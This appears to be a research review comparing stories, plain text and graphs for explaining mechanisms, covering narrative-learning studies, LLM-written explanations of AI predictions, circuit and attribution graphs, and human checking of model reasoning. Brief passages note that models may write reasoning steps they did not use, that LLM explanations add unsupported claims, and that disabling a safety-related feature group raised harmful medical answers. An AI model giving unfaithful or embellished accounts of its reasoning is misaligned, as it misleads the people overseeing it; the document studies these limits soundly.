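| All | 150 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
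| Tests of memory | 57 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Tests of comprehension | 93 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Researchers tried to match the content | 42 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 |
| Delayed tests | 14 | 0.53 | −0.31 to 1.36 |

The results varied widely. A few effects were larger than three standard deviations in favour of stories, while some studies found that people did better with essays. Mar and colleagues estimate that chance accounts for only about 2% of this variation, but none of the study characteristics they examined reliably explained the rest. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some results less favourable to stories, mainly on memory, went unpublished.

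The most serious problem for anyone explaining a mechanism is that the stories and essays usually had different content. A story about friendship may be easier to understand than an essay about glaciers because friendship is an easier topic. In the studies that tried to match the content, the average advantage was almost the same, but the interval includes zero. These studies can't establish that a story helps when the facts are the same.

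In one of the studies, *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 undergraduates about a real mechanism, the circulatory system, using either narrative or expository text. Mar and colleagues report that story readers scored 34% on memory, compared with 30% or 31% for exposition readers, and 17% on comprehension, compared with 18% or 20%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

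### The same causal facts in two texts

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more strictly. Their software listed the facts of a causal graph, and a language model wrote two texts from that list. The direct text stated how the variables affect each other. The story added a fictional character with a goal and presented the same changes as a sequence of events. Automatic checks and human reviewers then looked for errors and unsupported causal claims. The paired texts differed in length by less than 10%.

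In the first study, 240 adults in China saw causal graphs about private tutoring and interest rates. Half read direct texts and half read stories. Everyone saw the same graphs and numbers and answered the same six questions, which covered three kinds of causal reasoning:

- **Common causes.** Students who get more tutoring may have lower average scores because weak students are more likely to get it.
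- **Selected cases.** Looking only at students with the highest scores can create a correlation between two causes of high scores that are otherwise unrelated.
- **Total effects.** Tutoring affects scores partly by changing how much students study alone. Someone who wants to know its total effect should not hold self-study constant, because that removes part of the effect.

People answered 91.5% of the questions correctly with stories and 87.9% with direct texts. The researchers compared the groups using an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the groups did equally well.

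Deng and colleagues' primary model, which estimates how much a story would change a given person's odds, gave a ratio of 1.55 with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 7.10, which is compatible with considerable harm or considerable good. A secondary model, which compares the averages of the two groups, gave a ratio of 1.89 with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48, which only just excludes no difference. A simpler comparison of total scores found no significant difference (5.49 out of 6 against 5.28, p = 0.211). The researchers had chosen the primary model for their main test, so the secondary result is at most a weak hint that stories help.

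The questions were so easy that more than three quarters of the participants got all six right, which left little room for either text to do better. Stories had their clearest advantage on total effects, estimated at 9 percentage points (interval 3 to 15) in the secondary model. Perhaps following a character through tutoring, self-study and the test helps readers remember that self-study is part of how tutoring works. But only two questions covered total effects, and the primary model did not confirm the advantage.

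Readers of stories felt more present in the situation than readers of plain exposition, with average ratings of 5.77 and 5.22 out of 7. They did not find the texts reliably more vivid or less effort to read. The study can't show how well a story works alone, because everyone also had the graph. It also can't show whether either text helped, because no group had only the graph.

### What people used each format for

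For the second study, Deng and colleagues recruited another 24 people with little or no training in causal inference. In sessions of about 40 minutes, the participants worked on six tasks about rice farming, tutoring and supply chains. They could change variables in an interactive graph and open the direct text or the story whenever they liked.

All 24 participants used the graph, its numbers or its colours to work out what was connected to what. Twenty also used the direct text to check details, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. They often searched it for a variable's name or read only the end.

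The story mainly helped with unfamiliar subjects. One participant did not understand why the leaf area of rice plants was connected to "lodging", which is when the plants fall over. They learned from the story that plants with too much leaf are more likely to fall. The same participant complained that the story contained unnecessary information, and seven people in all found the characters or plot distracting. Some people got a rough idea from the story and then checked it against the direct text.

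Deng and colleagues report that 23 of the 24 people either used the story or recognised its value. This figure includes people who only said the story could be useful, so it doesn't measure how many used it. At least one person never opened it.

The study offers useful ideas about how people combine formats, but it can't show that their choices led to better answers, because the researchers did not compare accuracy between people who made different choices. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so people may have opened the texts less often in later tasks because they had learned to use the graph. The interviewers also asked directly whether the story explained the mechanism, which may have prompted some of the praise. Designers could reasonably show the graph first and let readers open a story if the subject is new to them.

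### Two parallel paths told as one sequence

A story has to put events one after another, even if they happen side by side. Many cars have separate hydraulic circuits for the front and rear brakes, so that a leak in one does not disable the other:

```
               +--> front circuit --> front brakes grip --+
pedal pressed -+                                          +--> car slows
               +--> rear circuit ---> rear brakes grip ---+
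```

Ana's story might describe them like this:

> Ana stamped on the pedal. Fluid rushed towards the front wheels, and the front brakes gripped. Then the rear brakes gripped too, and the car slowed.

Every sentence is acceptable as a description of what happened, but a reader could easily come away with a different mechanism:

pedal pressed → front brakes grip → rear brakes grip → car slows

If the front circuit leaks, the chain implies that the rear brakes won't grip either and the car won't slow, whereas the graph implies that the rear brakes still grip and the car slows less quickly. The chain fails the test for necessity, because the rear brakes would have gripped even if the front ones had not.

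When a story describes a car's two brake circuits one after the other, readers can easily assume that the first sets off the second, because each event in a story is usually a consequence of the last. An expository writer also has to describe one circuit before the other, but can begin by stating that there are two and that neither depends on the other. A storyteller can show this by writing "at the same moment", or by adding a scene in which the front circuit bursts and the rear brakes stop the car. With ten parallel paths, either solution would make the story tedious.

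Seventeen of the 24 participants in the second study by Deng and colleagues mentioned a related difficulty with competing paths, multiple causes or the need to hold other variables constant. One wanted to know how changing one factor would affect another if nothing else changed. A line chart or a simpler graph could show this, but adding more events to a story would not.

### Invented purposes and unsupported conclusions

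A story about a mechanism can mislead readers if it gives desires to parts that have none. *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) gives the example of a story about making ethanol from grain, in which the yeast is a picky eater that refuses its lunch of sugar until the temperature is comfortable. Dahlstrom considers this acceptable if the story gets the ingredients and conditions right, and it may well help people remember that temperature matters. But a picky child will eat once hungry enough, and a reader who expects the same of yeast will predict wrongly.

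Stories can also persuade people without good reasons. Dahlstrom explains that claims in a story don't have to be justified, because the events seem to demonstrate them. Linking the events by cause and effect also makes the ending seem inevitable, even when many other endings were possible. A story about a driver whose pedal sank because of a worn seal may convince readers that worn seals are the usual cause, although leaks were just as common in the garage's 1,000 cars. When a news report contains both statistics and individual cases, the cases influence readers' impressions more.

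Stories do not always persuade. Dahlstrom notes that a meta-analysis of stories about health found mixed results, and that people resist a story when they notice that it is meant to persuade them. In the first study by Deng and colleagues, story readers trusted the explanation slightly less than readers of the direct text did, although the difference could be due to chance. The study's texts also stated the limits of the causal model, which ordinary stories seldom do.

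### Software that writes stories about AI decisions

Several research groups use language models to turn technical explanations of an AI system's predictions into prose. Many start from SHAP, a method that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. For a rejected loan, SHAP might give large negative numbers to unemployment and low savings. These numbers do not show the steps inside the model, so they convey much less about a mechanism than a causal graph does.

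Researchers in this field use "narrative" more loosely than psychologists do. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any explanation in natural language. One of its examples states that a house's living space adds about $16,400 to its predicted price, which is exposition by most definitions. *GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) explains predictions about items in a network, such as basketball players connected on Twitter. It reserves "narrative" for a story-like account that relates the inputs to each other in context, and calls a bare list of important inputs a description.

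The tests of these systems measured different things:

| System | What the researchers measured | Did they test readers' understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Explingo | A second language model's grades for accuracy, completeness and style, plus a conciseness score based on word count | No |
| GraphXAIN | Ratings by machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 95% of whom called the stories a valuable addition | No |
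| XAIstories | Ratings in four surveys, plus a comprehension test in one | Yes, against SHAP charts |

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 68 people understood decisions on loan applications. Each kind of question appeared once with a story and once with a SHAP chart. People chose the best one-sentence summary of the decision 83.8% of the time with a story and 33.8% with a chart. When asked how a change in two inputs would affect the decision, they were right 64.7% of the time with stories and 48.5% with charts. Stories had no reliable advantage for recognising a correct statement about the explanation (67.6% against 61.7%), and the two formats tied when people had to make the loan decision themselves.

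The large advantage for summaries is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had instructed the language model to end each story with a summary. The result for changed inputs is better evidence that people understood something. But SHAP charts are hard to read without training, so a short plain text, which the study did not include, might have done as well as the story.

The ratings are a poor guide to whether the stories are true. In another of the surveys, 82 people wrote their own explanations for mistakes by an image classifier, then compared them with a language model's. In one case, the classifier had labelled a picture of a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. Given this fact, the language model wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That is plausible, but the blurring shows only that the cloud affected the label,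 not why. People found such stories at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time, and 66.8% of the time when the language model was not told which part of the picture mattered.

Even the sample stories contain additions and errors. In a loan story by Martens and colleagues, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the data list the applicant as renting. A basketball story by Cedro and Martens includes the claim that small forwards often earn more because of their versatility, but the underlying explanation showed only that the player's position mattered to the prediction. Five data scientists in the XAIstories surveys objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong, and one described them as "postulating beyond the facts".

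Software can catch some of these errors. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any text that gets a low grade and showing the original chart instead. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second language model extracts the claims from a story so that software can compare them with the SHAP table. This would catch an input with the wrong value, but it couldn't check an added explanation of why small forwards earn more, because the table doesn't contain reasons. For such additions, the researchers explored measures such as perplexity, which is lower when the wording is more predictable to a language model, so a false reason that sounds ordinary could easily pass.

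## How are circuits inside neural networks presented to readers?

Circuit diagrams, unlike SHAP charts, are meant to show the steps inside a model. Researchers have changed these diagrams several times since 2020, and nodes and arrows mean something different in each version.

### Pictures joined by weights

Early circuit diagrams explained networks that recognise images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws each feature as a picture of what activates it. The lines between features represent weights, the strengths of the connections. A positive weight makes the next feature more active, and a negative one makes it less active. Readers can see how a network combines wheels and windows into a car, or eyes, a snout, fur and a tongue into a dog's head.

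The weights stay the same once training ends, so these diagrams describe how the network handles any image. The pictures also let readers judge what a feature responds to without relying on someone else's label. But a feature that responds to legal language is hard to draw, so researchers who moved on to language models had to describe most features in words.

### Attention heads grouped by role

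*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model has to choose "Mary", the indirect object, over "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

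The nodes in their diagram are attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position in the text to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Wang and colleagues found 26 that contribute to this task and sorted them into seven groups by role. The main route passes through three groups:

duplicate token heads → S-inhibition heads → name mover heads → "Mary"

Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") shift the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

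The arrows in the full diagram show which word positions each group of heads reads from and writes to, but not how strongly the group affects the answer. The diagram also includes heads that a short summary would probably omit. Some make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty for mistakes, and others take over only when researchers disable the usual name movers.

The diagram also leaves out GPT-2's MLPs, the layers that process the information at each word's position separately, so a reader could easily conclude that the attention heads do everything. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task, but they left the role of these layers for later work.

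Errors in a text about the same circuit can be hard to spot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of it by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the score of the subject's name at the end of the sentence. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, those heads act on the name mover heads, which then affect the output. GPT-5's description reads well, but a graph drawn from it would wrongly connect the S-inhibition heads directly to the output.

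### How researchers make an attribution graph

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced a more detailed kind of diagram, the attribution graph, which shows how a language model produced one output from one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a "replacement model" that imitates the MLP layers using features, which are easier to interpret than single units. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average word.

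An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- words in the prompt
- features that are active on the prompt
- likely next words
- error nodes, which represent activity that the replacement model failed to reproduce

Each arrow from one feature to another has a strength:

strength = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

For example, if a feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to another feature is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 2. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total exceeds a threshold. A different prompt would produce different activities and therefore different arrows, whereas the lines in the 2020 diagrams apply to every image.

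Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph to the nodes and arrows that most affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues show what this costs with a graph of how a model completes an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Input from error nodes and from nodes that pruning removed counts as unexplained.

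Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and combine features with similar roles into supernodes. In another example, the model has to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so researchers combine the three features into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

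*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It includes a simplified diagram of the supernodes, a written walk-through and an interactive version of the detailed graph. In the detailed graph, a node's height depends on the longest path to it from the prompt, so arrows always point upwards.

The interactive graph takes practice to use, and Lindsey and colleagues say readers can understand the paper without it. They report that a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs of other models. People can explore these graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

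### From Dallas to Austin

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could produce this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

A raw attribution graph shows individual features. The fragment below is invented, but it follows the paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe:

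```
Dallas  --> d1, d2
d1      --> t1, t2
d2      --> t2, a1
t1      --> a1, a2
t2      --> a1, "Austin"
capital --> c1, c2
c1      --> s1
c2      --> s1, s2
s1      --> a1, "Austin"
s2      --> a2
error   --> t1, a2
a1      --> n1, "Austin"
a2      --> "Austin"
n1      --| "Austin"
```

The letters stand for features that represent Dallas (d), Texas (t) and the word "capital" (c), features that promote saying a capital (s) or "Austin" (a), and a feature that suppresses "Austin" (n). The bar in the last line means inhibition. Even this fragment has 11 features and 24 arrows, and it is hard to see a mechanism in it.

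Grouping the features and keeping only the main paths gives a much clearer graph:

```
Dallas ---> Texas -----------+
                             +---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
capital --> say a capital ---+
```

As a paragraph, it becomes:

> The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together, these features activate others that promote "Austin", which becomes the most likely next word.

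Real graphs are far larger than the fragment. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give figures for nearly the same prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

| Graph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grouping | 1,182 | none | | |
| Grouped by software | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Grouped by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

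The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that flows through the grouped features. The handmade version is the easiest to read, but it accounts for only 30% of that influence.

The number of features also depends heavily on the researchers' settings. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a different set of features and stricter pruning in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, and their Dallas graph for the same model has 42 features before grouping.

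### What each version leaves out

| Step | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Building the graph | Inactive features, the reasons for the model's attention, and whatever lies behind the error nodes |
| Pruning | Weak paths |
| Grouping | Differences between features in the same supernode, and features that nobody grouped |
| Writing a paragraph | The strength of each influence, and any path or inhibition that the writer doesn't mention |

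Leaving out a path can change the answer to the researchers' question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features for Dallas promote "Austin" directly, as in the arrow from d2 to a1 in the fragment. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut. A reader of the grouped graph or the paragraph above would think that Dallas matters only because it leads to Texas.

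The feature that discourages "Austin" also disappeared from both. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure. The omission may not matter much in this example. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a group of units in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, that discourages the names of southern capitals. Turning it off raised the probability of "Austin" only from 96.5% to 98.4%.

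Inhibition can matter much more when it turns a feature off completely, because attribution graphs normally show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, so they are missing from the graph for a question about him, even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing that graph with one for a question about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

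Error nodes at least show readers that something is missing. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a request with scrambled words, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The grouped graph and the paragraph about Dallas have no error nodes, so readers cannot tell from them that anything is missing.

The 2025 graphs also don't explain the model's attention. In one multiple-choice question, the model correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to features for the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

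### Does the graph match the model?

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In a test on a small research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next word as the original for half the prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the two models may still compute those outputs differently.

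Researchers therefore test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, while the features for saying a capital barely changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

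The evidence for the finer details of these graphs is weaker. Researchers usually test the graphs by changing whole supernodes and checking only the direction of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. The published examples are also the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

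A circuit diagram can mislabel a feature even if its arrows are right. Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check a feature against every relevant input. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had mislabelled some features by relying only on examples of text. They had thought, for instance, that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Most features can't be checked this completely, so other labels probably contain similar mistakes.

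In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, which they also apply to their own graphs. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

Suppose that Texas features add 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, and features for saying a capital add 2. If the "say Austin" feature's threshold is 4, it activates only when both sources are present. If the threshold is 1, either source is enough. The arrows in the diagram are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them whether the sources combine as AND or OR.

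Bushnaq and colleagues add that common ways of calculating the arrows can give the wrong strength. These methods estimate the effect of a small change to the source, which can be tiny when an attention head is already focused almost entirely on one word. Removing the source altogether might still have a large effect. This is a strong reason not to use an attribution graph to predict how a model will respond to very different inputs, but it matters less if the goal is to find a path worth testing. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

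### Software that groups and labels features

Grouping features by hand is too slow for thousands of prompts. In 2026, several teams published ways to automate it.

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, tests each feature on a few related sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Fixed rules classified one feature as promoting saying "capital" because, in the related sentences, it also responded to "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". The feature had responded to "is" in the original prompt, so that prompt alone might have suggested that it represented the word "is". Researchers can trace each classification to the rule that produced it.

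To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about 49 other states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the software's groups for the Dallas prompt, 38 with the groups made by hand, and none with random features. The groups made by hand did nearly as well with far fewer features, so a short graph can show where to intervene even if it accounts for little of the total influence. However, the researchers counted a state as a success if any of the several combinations of features and strengths they tried worked.

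ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues, groups units that respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the output. It separates units with opposite effects, so a group is less likely to hide inhibition. One language model then writes a label for each group. Another receives only the label and the text, and predicts how strongly each word activates the group or how the group affects each possible next word. A label scores higher when these predictions are closer to the measured values.

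Labels written by software and by a human expert for the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B predicted the effects of the prompt's words about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The software's labels were better at predicting effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). But the software's labels could be the best of 20 attempts, and the comparison involved only one expert and eight groups.

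Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give harmful medical advice. Turning off one group, which the software had labelled "pills safety redirect", raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. This use is more demanding than the Dallas example because researchers had not already worked out the circuit by hand.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a graph with around 585 features. On 100 questions about the capital of a state or country, the software found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, 97 times. It missed the relevant features in two of the other three cases, and the pruned graph contained none in the third.

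GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and was presumably trained on text that says where Dallas is, so it may be biased toward finding a Texas group. The researchers checked that the groups matter by changing them in the original model. Suppressing a group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. These tests support the intermediate step, but not the rest of each graph. The sorting doesn't use the arrows between features or the features' positions in the model, and on arithmetic problems its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

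When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for mechanisms they didn't expect. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text mentions no water. When the model continued the sentence, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

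### Translating activity directly into text

All these systems first build a graph and then describe it in words, so the description can't include anything missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call their graphs a stepping stone to better methods and warn that the graphs would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety. Finding no problem in the graphs would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

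Arora and colleagues note the alternative of training language models to translate another model's internal activity directly into text. They cite the "predictive concept decoders" of Huang and colleagues (2025) and the "activation oracles" of Karvonen and colleagues (2026).

A translation such as "the model is thinking about Texas" is easier to read than any of the graphs, but it doesn't show where the Texas features got their input or what they affect. A fluent sentence can also be wrong, as GPT-5's account of the S-inhibition heads was. To find out whether Texas matters to the answer, researchers would still have to change the model's internal activity, for example by replacing Texas with California, and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

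## Do graphs or text serve people better when they check an AI system's reasoning?

A reader can't check a claim about a circuit without experiments, such as the one that replaced Texas with California. Readers can more easily check the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, called its chain of thought, because each step is a claim about the problem. Several research groups have shown people this reasoning as text or as a graph and measured how well they notice mistakes. The results apply only indirectly to circuit graphs, because the graphs in these studies show what a model wrote, not the features and connections that produced its answer, and a model can write down steps that it didn't use.

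### Finding the faulty step in school mathematics

Suppose a bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and a model has to work out the area in square feet. It could explain its answer in a few sentences, or software could turn them into a graph:

```
10 tiles x 6 inches --> width: 5 feet ----+

+--> area: 50 square feet
20 tiles x 6 inches --> length: 10 feet --+
```

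If the model had converted 120 inches into 12 feet, the mistake would be in the box for the length, and the arrow shows that the area would be wrong too.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 undergraduates on problems like this one. Each student checked ten solutions in one format: plain text, interactive text, interactive code or an interactive graph. One solution was right, and the other nine each contained a different kind of deliberate error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. The students judged whether each solution was right and, if not, named the faulty step.

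| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were reliably better at judging solutions and locating errors with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. How well they judged solutions did not reliably differ among the interactive formats, and the differences in time between formats could be due to chance.

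The graph's boxes and arrows may explain only part of its lead over plain text. All the interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised its quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. The interactive text and the graph also showed one step at a time, and the graph had text beneath it. In judging solutions, the graph beat plain text by 12.1 percentage points and the interactive text beat it by 7.1. The 5-point difference is the best estimate of what the graph added, but it could be due to chance.

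The figures for locating errors are more informative than those for judging solutions, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Guessing which of a solution's four to seven steps is wrong is much harder. The graph's lead over plain text was larger for locating errors, at 19.1 points, but interactive text again achieved most of that gain. Some of the printed statistics are probably mistakes, because Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for judging solutions, locating errors and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures.

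### Rejecting wrong arguments and accepting right ones

A student who distrusts everything will catch every error but also reject good solutions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, measured both missed errors and wrongly rejected solutions, and they controlled the content more strictly. They gave a language model a problem and an answer, and it wrote an argument for that answer as a set of claims that support or oppose one another. Software then presented the same claims either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. Because the researchers chose the answers in advance, the arguments don't record how a model found its answer.

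The 204 participants each saw one format and one kind of problem. The verbal problems included working out when someone could have gone to the park, given the times of their other activities. In the visual problems, people picked the panel that completes a grid of shapes. Participants answered each problem, read the argument, and could then change their answer. Of the 15 arguments, ten led to the right answer and five to a wrong one.

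The researchers calculated four measures of trust. Suppose someone accepts eight of the ten right arguments and two of the five wrong ones. On the other three problems with wrong arguments, this person finds the right answer twice.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Right arguments accepted and wrong ones rejected, out of all arguments | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Over-trust | Wrong arguments followed, out of all wrong ones | 2 of 5 (40%) |
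| Under-trust | Right arguments rejected, out of all right ones | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Error correction | Wrong arguments rejected in favour of the right answer, out of all wrong ones | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The graph's effect depended on the kind of problem. The table below gives the result with graphs minus the result with text, in percentage points. The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's estimates of how the two kinds of problem differ, and those differences could be due to chance.

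| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −16.5 |
| Over-trust | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |

On verbal problems, people with graphs followed fewer wrong arguments and corrected more of them. The benefit was larger on hard problems, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Wang and colleagues found no reliable benefit on easy problems, but they could easily have missed a benefit there because only one of the five wrong arguments concerned an easy problem.

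Appropriate trust hardly changed on verbal problems because most of the arguments were right, and the graph didn't lead people to accept more of the right ones. If only one argument in ten had been wrong, the estimated changes in over-trust and under-trust would have roughly cancelled out. A graph like this one is therefore most useful when errors are common, or when missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

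People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. On verbal problems, people given graphs were less satisfied than those given text, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, and felt they had learned less. On visual problems, people given graphs were more satisfied by about the same amount and found the explanations more engaging and helpful. People found the graphs more demanding than text on both kinds of problem.

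### Why graphs hurt on visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the graph and the task. In a verbal problem, each box holds one claim and the arrows show which claims it depends on, so a reader can check the argument step by step. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in abstract statements, and the reader has to keep the puzzle in mind while working through the graph. This explanation resembles the match-mismatch conjecture about programming notations. Comments from participants support it, as several asked for colours or highlights on the puzzle itself.

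This account explains why a graph might not help with a visual puzzle, but it explains less well why the graph did worse than text. The text was also separate from the puzzle, and more than a quarter of the text readers who commented wanted marks on the picture too.

Two other differences could have contributed. In a sample of the arguments the researchers inspected, wrong conclusions from true evidence were most common in the verbal problems, while false or invented evidence was especially common in the visual ones. An arrow helps a reader consider whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, but the reader has to look at a shape to find out whether it is a triangle.

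The graph also shortened each statement and showed the full version only when the reader pointed at a box. In one of the software's instructions, for example, a sentence about shapes that cycle through medium, small and large becomes "left size: M-S-L cycle". People spent an average of 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle with the graph and 36.7 with the text, so some may have relied on labels they only half understood.

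Wang and colleagues also suggest that the graph made people feel they understood the reasoning, so they didn't really check it. The shorter times and higher ratings fit this idea. However, if the graph made arguments too convincing, its readers should have accepted more of the right arguments as well as more of the wrong ones. Instead, they rejected more of the right ones.

Similarly, the graph reduced over-trust more among people who enjoy demanding thinking than among others, but it also increased their under-trust more. They may have become more sceptical in general without getting better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

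The study is good evidence that the same graph format can help with one task and hurt with another. The size of the effect on wrong arguments is less certain, because the estimate comes from only five wrong arguments for each kind of problem.

### Reasoning with a hundred steps

The arguments in these experiments were short, but models often write much longer ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system for reasoning traces with dozens to more than a hundred steps. It places the steps along a line, with arcs that show how an error affects later steps. A second view groups the steps into sections and links each conclusion to its premises. Software checks facts against web sources and tests the logic, then marks suspicious steps in red.

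In one session, a mathematics student used the graph to check a 97-step solution. She started from the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In another session, a machine-learning student found that a model had first presented a baseball statistic as uncertain and then treated it as established. Both problems depend on a connection between distant steps, which a reader of a long text would struggle to find.

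Sixteen people used the system and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but only 5.44 for how clearly the arcs showed errors spreading. They commonly complained that crossing lines became impossible to follow when one step affected many others. They also found it easier to locate a faulty step than to explain what was wrong with it, especially when the error was a subtle logical one.

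These ratings can't show that the graph works better than text, because nobody checked the same reasoning with text alone. The red marks would also have helped in a plain list. In a test on 13 traces, though, the software found 80% of the faulty steps on average, but only 31% of the steps it marked were faulty.

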